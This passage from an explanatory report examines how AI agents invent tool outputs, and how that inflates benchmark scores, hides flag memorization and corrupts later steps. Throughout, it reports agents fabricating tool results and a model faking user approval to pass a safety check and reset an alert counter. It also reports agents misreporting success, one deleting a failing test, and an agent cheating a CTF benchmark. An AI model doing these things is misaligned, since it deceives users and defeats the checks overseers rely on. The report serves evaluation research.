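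The rule also misses cases. It doesn't flag an agent that runs one real command and invents the output of the next, because that agent has obtained some tool output. It also misses any invented observation that never reaches the final answer. Because the rule errs in both directions, the 0% to 42.5% range is neither an upper nor a lower bound on soliloquizing. The range is better evidence for the mechanism, since the overrun that lets a model write its own answer also lets it write its own observation.

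A direct count would need the model's raw completions, saved before the parser trims them. The researcher would search them for passages that look like tool output and check each one, in order, against the log of real tool outputs. Many harnesses discard everything after the first action. This protects the run but also deletes the evidence of soliloquizing, so a count based on the trimmed trace would be zero.

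### Rates in current models

The models in Gurram's table are old by the standards of late 2026, but developers' own tests of newer models cover related behaviour. For Claude Mythos Preview's system card (a report on the model's testing), Anthropic wrote 500 prompts that asked for a task such as reading a file or querying a database, without connecting the tool that the task required. An honest model should say that it lacks the tool. Earlier Claude models "frequently emitted fabricated tool-call and tool-result blocks", as though a shell or database had run. Mythos Preview consistently said that it had no tool and offered an alternative, such as a command for the user to run.

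A fabricated tool-result block counts as soliloquizing under the working definition, so this is the closest match in a recent developer's report. But these were single questions with no environment to wait for, and Anthropic doesn't say how many of the hallucinated responses contained such blocks.

*Anthropic Claude Opus 4.7 has a 92% honesty rate, fewer hallucinations* (2026), a news article, reports that on prompts requesting an unavailable tool, Mythos Preview scored 84.8% overall and Opus 4.7 scored 89.5%, which means they failed on roughly 15% and 10%. Those failure rates probably overstate the problem in ordinary use, because Anthropic had filtered the Mythos Preview prompts for ones on which an earlier model, Opus 4.6, tended to hallucinate. The filtering also inflates Opus 4.6's failure rate, so comparing it with later models exaggerates the improvement.

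Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model released in September, reports much lower rates for a different behaviour. An automated classifier looked for training episodes in which the model's final report contradicted what the model had done. In environments that the models shared, it flagged 0.59% of episodes for Opus 4.6 and 0.18% for Mythos 5.1. The true rates are probably higher, because the classifier flags only clear-cut cases. It also counts false reports of every kind, and would catch an invented observation only if the invented result appeared in the final report.

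The same system card describes invented observations from real use inside the company. A check required the user's explicit approval before a destructive operation, and Fable 5.1 satisfied it with a made-up quotation from the user. In another case, the model was counting consecutive alerts that no human had answered. It claimed that a user, whose name it had made up, had told it "well done Claude!", and it reset the counter. In both cases the model invented a message from a person rather than a tool, but it still supplied an input it should have waited for. Anthropic puts the categories containing these cases at under 0.01% and under 0.001% of monitored completions. An agent's run can include hundreds of completions, so the share of runs affected could be considerably higher.

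## What invented observations do to benchmark scores and to reliability

An agent that relies on an invented observation often gets the task wrong and scores lower. If the grader accepts the answer anyway, the score is misleading because the agent gets credit for work it didn't do.

### Credit for work the agent did not do

Gurram graded the same 306 runs of Gemini-2.0-Flash in two ways. A text-matching rule passed 63.4% of them, while the validator, which checks the executed calls and their outputs, passed 5.6%. The model executed no tools in 94% of these runs.

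The text-matching rule passed any answer that contained the opening characters of a stored reference answer or one of its first few longer words. But the references in this benchmark only describe the task. One reads "Weather analysis for Mumbai", so an answer with an invented temperature passes if it mentions the city. A majority vote of three language-model judges was stricter but still passed 29.4% of the runs, because the judges used the same references.

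The text-matching rule also changed the ranking of models. Of the seven that Gurram compared, o3-mini came first under the validator (77.1%, though on only 35 runs) and sixth under the rule. This is an extreme case, because none of the references contained the answer. A benchmark that stored the true temperature would reject most invented temperatures.

Gemini-2.0-Flash also looked robust to corrupted tool calls because it hardly ever ran a tool, which left the harness almost nothing to corrupt. When the harness altered one argument of an agent's first tool call, the error rate across 1,085 pairs of runs rose from 52.4% to 74.5%, but Gemini-2.0-Flash's rose only from 94.9% to 95.4%. An earlier version of Gurram's analysis had wrongly credited the model with rejecting 95% of the corrupted calls. A robustness score therefore means little without the share of runs in which the agent used a tool.

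### When an invented observation contains the right flag

A CTF benchmark seems safer, because the agent has to submit an exact string. But Abramovich and colleagues came across soliloquizing while analysing data leakage, and a correct flag would connect the two. Suppose a model writes a command to decrypt a file, invents the output, and includes the correct flag in it. One could argue that the model memorized the flag:

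1. The flag appeared in the model's own text before it appeared in the prompt or any tool output.
2. The model could not have worked out the flag from material it already had.
3. The chance of guessing the flag is negligible.
4. So the model learned the flag in training.

The third premise is very strong for a random flag. If the flag has 16 hexadecimal characters, one guess succeeds with probability 16⁻¹⁶, or about 5 in 10²⁰. Even a billion different guesses would have only about a 5 in 10¹¹ chance of including the flag.

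Many real flags, however, are readable phrases. *CTFusion* (Lee, Bae and Yun, 2026) gives an example from NYU CTF Bench, a challenge called "target_practice" whose description begins "Aim carefully". Its flag is `csawctf{y0ure_a_m4s7er4im3r}`, or "you're a master aimer" with some letters changed to digits. Ten of the letters have a common digit substitute, so a model that guessed the phrase would still have to choose among 2¹⁰, or 1,024, spellings. If it had a 1 in 10,000 chance of guessing the phrase (a made-up figure) and chose a spelling at random, it would get the flag right about once in 10 million tries. That is still unlikely, but almost two trillion times more likely than guessing the random string.

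Models seem to be bad at guessing flags. CAISI, a US government centre that tests AI models, searched its records of 14 models on Cybench, a set of 40 CTF tasks. Every model had tried at least once to guess a flag from words and clues in the prompt, but none had succeeded.

The second premise is more often wrong. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (Milner, Shao et al., 2026) traced 1,056 correct flags from six recent models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT 5.5, to where each first appeared. For 127 of them, that was the model's reasoning rather than a tool's output. Human reviewers concluded that the model had worked out 115 of these and recalled only nine from memory. The other three were a lucky guess, a leak from the run's own context and an unclear case. The proportions could differ for flags inside invented tool output, which the paper did not count separately.

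One of their case studies is close to what the argument describes. DeepSeek V4 Pro needed to run a program to get the flag, but every attempt to download it failed, and the local files it found were empty. The model then called the challenge "well-known" and produced the correct flag.

A case like this is good evidence that the model had seen that challenge. But finding no such cases doesn't show that a benchmark is free of leakage. A model may have memorized how to solve a challenge but not its flag, so it runs the right commands and reads the flag from a real observation. A model that has memorized the flag may still wait for the tool's output, and it can't invent that output if the harness stops generation after each action.

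Suppose a researcher runs 200 tasks and finds no memorized flags in invented observations. With 95% confidence, such flags occur in at most about 3/200, or 1.5%, of tasks. But if a model writes the flag into an invented observation in only one of every twenty tasks it has memorized, it could still have memorized up to about 30% of the tasks.

### Static and live contests

Researchers can also look for leakage by testing agents on new challenges, which doesn't require catching a model reciting a flag. Lee and colleagues ran two agents, EnIGMA and D-CIPHER, on 180 NYU CTF Bench problems from 2017 to 2023 and on five live competitions in 2025, whose challenges no model could have seen in training. With three attempts at each problem, the agents overall solved 14.4% of the old problems and 6.3% of the new ones. EnIGMA alone solved 16.3% of the old and 7.2% of the new.

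Leakage may explain some of this gap, but the new problems may also have been harder. Ratings from CTFtime, a site that tracks competitions, suggest that the two sets were about equally difficult, though the site rates whole events, not individual problems. Lee and colleagues call their analysis "suggestive rather than conclusive".

The survey by He and colleagues misreports this work. It says *CTFusion* detected 71 "memorization events" and found that the success rate dropped by 29% once they were removed, and a figure caption gives the drop as 29 percentage points. In the original paper, the 71 events are attempts to cheat by a version of D-CIPHER with web search. The agent copied a flag from an outside source in 63 cases and looked up a published solution in eight. In one case, it installed the benchmark's own Python package and printed the flag. Lee and colleagues explicitly distinguish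 such cheating from memorization in training. It isn't soliloquizing either, because the flag came from a real observation.

The 29% comes from a separate experiment in which the ordinary D-CIPHER was told not to use any pre-trained knowledge about the challenge. It solved 35 of 360 problems instead of 49, so its success rate fell from 13.6% to 9.7%, a relative drop of 29% (3.9 percentage points).

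Even the correct figure is weak evidence of memorization. If the two sets of results were independent samples, chance alone would produce a gap this large about one time in ten. The instruction to rely only on its own reasoning may also have made the agent less likely to use ordinary security knowledge. And a model may not be able to avoid using what it has memorized.

Recalled flags account for only a small part of the unearned credit in the data from Milner and colleagues. They found 151 flags that the agent could read without carrying out an attack, and 17 that it had recalled or looked up. The count of 17 doesn't include remembered methods, which would look like ordinary skill.

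### How one invented result misleads later steps

Outside a benchmark, the main concern is that an agent will act on a result it invented. Suppose the agent that invented a count of 1,000 rows for `orders.csv` has to report the average order value. It runs a real command to add up the order values, gets $420,850 and divides by 1,000. It reports an average of $420.85, but there are 8,417 orders, so the true average is $50. Every step after the invented count is sound, so checking those steps individually would not reveal the error.

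Agents often fail to recover from a misleading result even when it contains a clue that something is wrong, and an invented observation would usually contain no such clue. In Gurram's altered runs, for example, the clue might be that the reply was about the wrong city. In 516 pairs of runs, the agent answered correctly without the alteration, but in 286 of those pairs (55%) it answered incorrectly when the result was altered. In 157 of the 286, it never repeated the call with the correct argument.

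Errors in the history can also make new errors more likely. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a list of words with a number for each, then sent them one word at a time and asked them to keep a running total. They edited the history to make a chosen share of the model's earlier totals wrong. The more errors they inserted, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. They counted an update as correct if the model added the right number to the previous total, even if that total was wrong, so the drop in accuracy wasn't just due to wrong totals being carried forward. Larger models were no less affected.

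Recent models that reason before answering did not show this effect. But the list of numbers stayed in the prompt, so they had everything they needed to find the right total. A model that has invented a row count can't correct it by rereading its history and has to run the command instead.

### Whether better reasoning helps

Training a model to reason may make invented results more common. In *The Reasoning Trap*, Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025) wrote requests that a model could answer only with a particular tool, such as asking for the current time in a named place. They withheld the tool and had a judge model count how often the tested model made one up. Qwen2.5-7B did so for 34.8% of 296 requests. They then trained it on tool-use tasks with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. The rate rose to 90.2% when this training required the model to think before acting,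 compared with 41.4% when it did not.

Yin and colleagues conclude that the increase is most closely associated with the reasoning step. But the model that had to think also learned the training task much better, with a reward of 0.45 against 0.28, so some of the difference may come from how much the training changed the model. Reinforcement learning on school mathematics without tools also raised the rate, which suggests that the effect isn't just a habit of calling tools.

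The effect was much smaller in models that let users switch reasoning on and off. With reasoning on, the rate rose from 4.1% to 5.4% for Qwen3-8B, a difference of about four answers, and from 5.1% to 8.8% for Qwen3-32B.

Yin and colleagues also tried to reduce the problem in the model trained to think. Telling it not to use tools it hadn't been given lowered the rate only from 90.2% to 87.5%. Training it to prefer honest responses lowered the rate to 55.8%, but its reward on ordinary tool tasks fell from 0.45 to 0.34.

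This measures soliloquizing only indirectly, because the requests took a single step and there was no real tool to wait for. The models were also small. Other evidence suggests the opposite. Kaynar and colleagues' agents fabricated more often when they had to act without reasoning first, and Claude Mythos Preview was more honest about missing tools than earlier Claude models. Reasoning probably helps a model notice problems in results it has received, but training that rewards only success may still teach it to make up a result when it has none.

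### Misreported success in real coding sessions

*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examines how often agents mislead their users in ordinary work. Transluce's study covers about 8,600 coding sessions, some from a public dataset called SWE-chat and the rest from Transluce's own staff and systems. A judge model flagged sessions where the agent overstated its success, and marked cases as severe if they were flagrant or had serious consequences. In one example, an agent reported that it had converted a set of tests, but it had deleted one it couldn't get to work.

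The judge found severe overstatement in 1.8% of the public sessions and 0.1% of Transluce's own sessions. The headline figure of around 2% applies only to the public dataset, and the rate for the two datasets combined is about 1%. Different models worked on different kinds of sessions, so the data can't show which model is most reliable.

Most of this behaviour is probably not soliloquizing. The agent that deleted the test had real tool output and misreported its work. Some agents falsely claimed that a review agent had approved their work, which is closer to soliloquizing because the approval should have come from outside the model. The study doesn't report how many of these claims followed an invented observation.

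### What evaluators can do

Evaluators can read the traces behind a score. The UK AI Security Institute examined 6,390 traces from nine models on its capture-the-flag (CTF) tasks. In about 30% of one model's traces, the model spent around 800 messages almost entirely on refusing the task, often by submitting the refusal as if it were a flag. Someone who saw only the pass rate would have taken these for failed attempts, when the model had barely tried.

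The institute also used GPT-4.1 to search for particular kinds of statement. Checking 90 long traces for one kind cost about £30. At that price, checking all 6,390 traces would cost about £2,100, though many were shorter. This scanner could not have confirmed a case of soliloquizing, because it read the model's messages one at a time, without the tool calls or outputs.

A checker needs the whole sequence of actions and results to tell whether a flag was earned. Milner and colleagues tried to identify unearned flags from keywords in the command that produced them, but their detector marked 29.0% of the unearned flags and 28.2% of the earned ones as unearned, so it was almost useless. Their full method reconstructs each run in order, and security researchers who rechecked a sample of 92 runs mostly agreed with its results. But people still had to review all 127 flags that first appeared in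 a model's reasoning.

Judge models can also be unreliable. In a joint exercise by several governments' AI safety bodies, Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026, *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*) compared two judge models with human annotators in assessing whether agents had behaved safely, which is harder to define than whether a tool ran. The judges disagreed with the annotators on 10% to 34% of French tasks and 25% to 52% of Hindi ones, depending on the judge and the type of risk.

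Checking the final state of the environment takes less work and doesn't depend on the agent's account. It would show that the agent only imagined deleting `report.txt`, for instance. But it doesn't help with tasks that only require reading information, such as counting rows, because they leave no change to check. It also doesn't show how the agent got the result. In one CAISI test, GPT-4o was supposed to take down a server by exploiting a particular software flaw. Instead, it kept sending random data until the server stopped responding, and the grader counted this as a success.

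Evaluators who find invalid runs should report how many there were alongside the score, because the way those runs are counted can change the score. Suppose an agent attempts 200 tasks and solves 40, but 50 of its runs, including 10 of the successful ones, depend on invented observations. The raw score is 20%. Counting the 50 runs as failures gives 30 out of 200, or 15%. Excluding them gives 30 out of 150, which is 20% again, so the score alone would not show that a quarter of the runs were invalid.

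Stricter scoring can also penalize legitimate work. When Milner and colleagues counted only flags backed by an observed attack, every model's score fell by 17.4% to 22.6%, and the ranking changed. But this rule also excluded the 115 flags that models had worked out in their reasoning.

Evaluators could avoid part of the problem in some CTF tasks by generating a new random flag for each run. A memorized flag would then be wrong, and a correct flag would almost certainly have come from the environment. This works only if they can change the flag without rebuilding the challenge, and a model that remembers the solution would still have an advantage.
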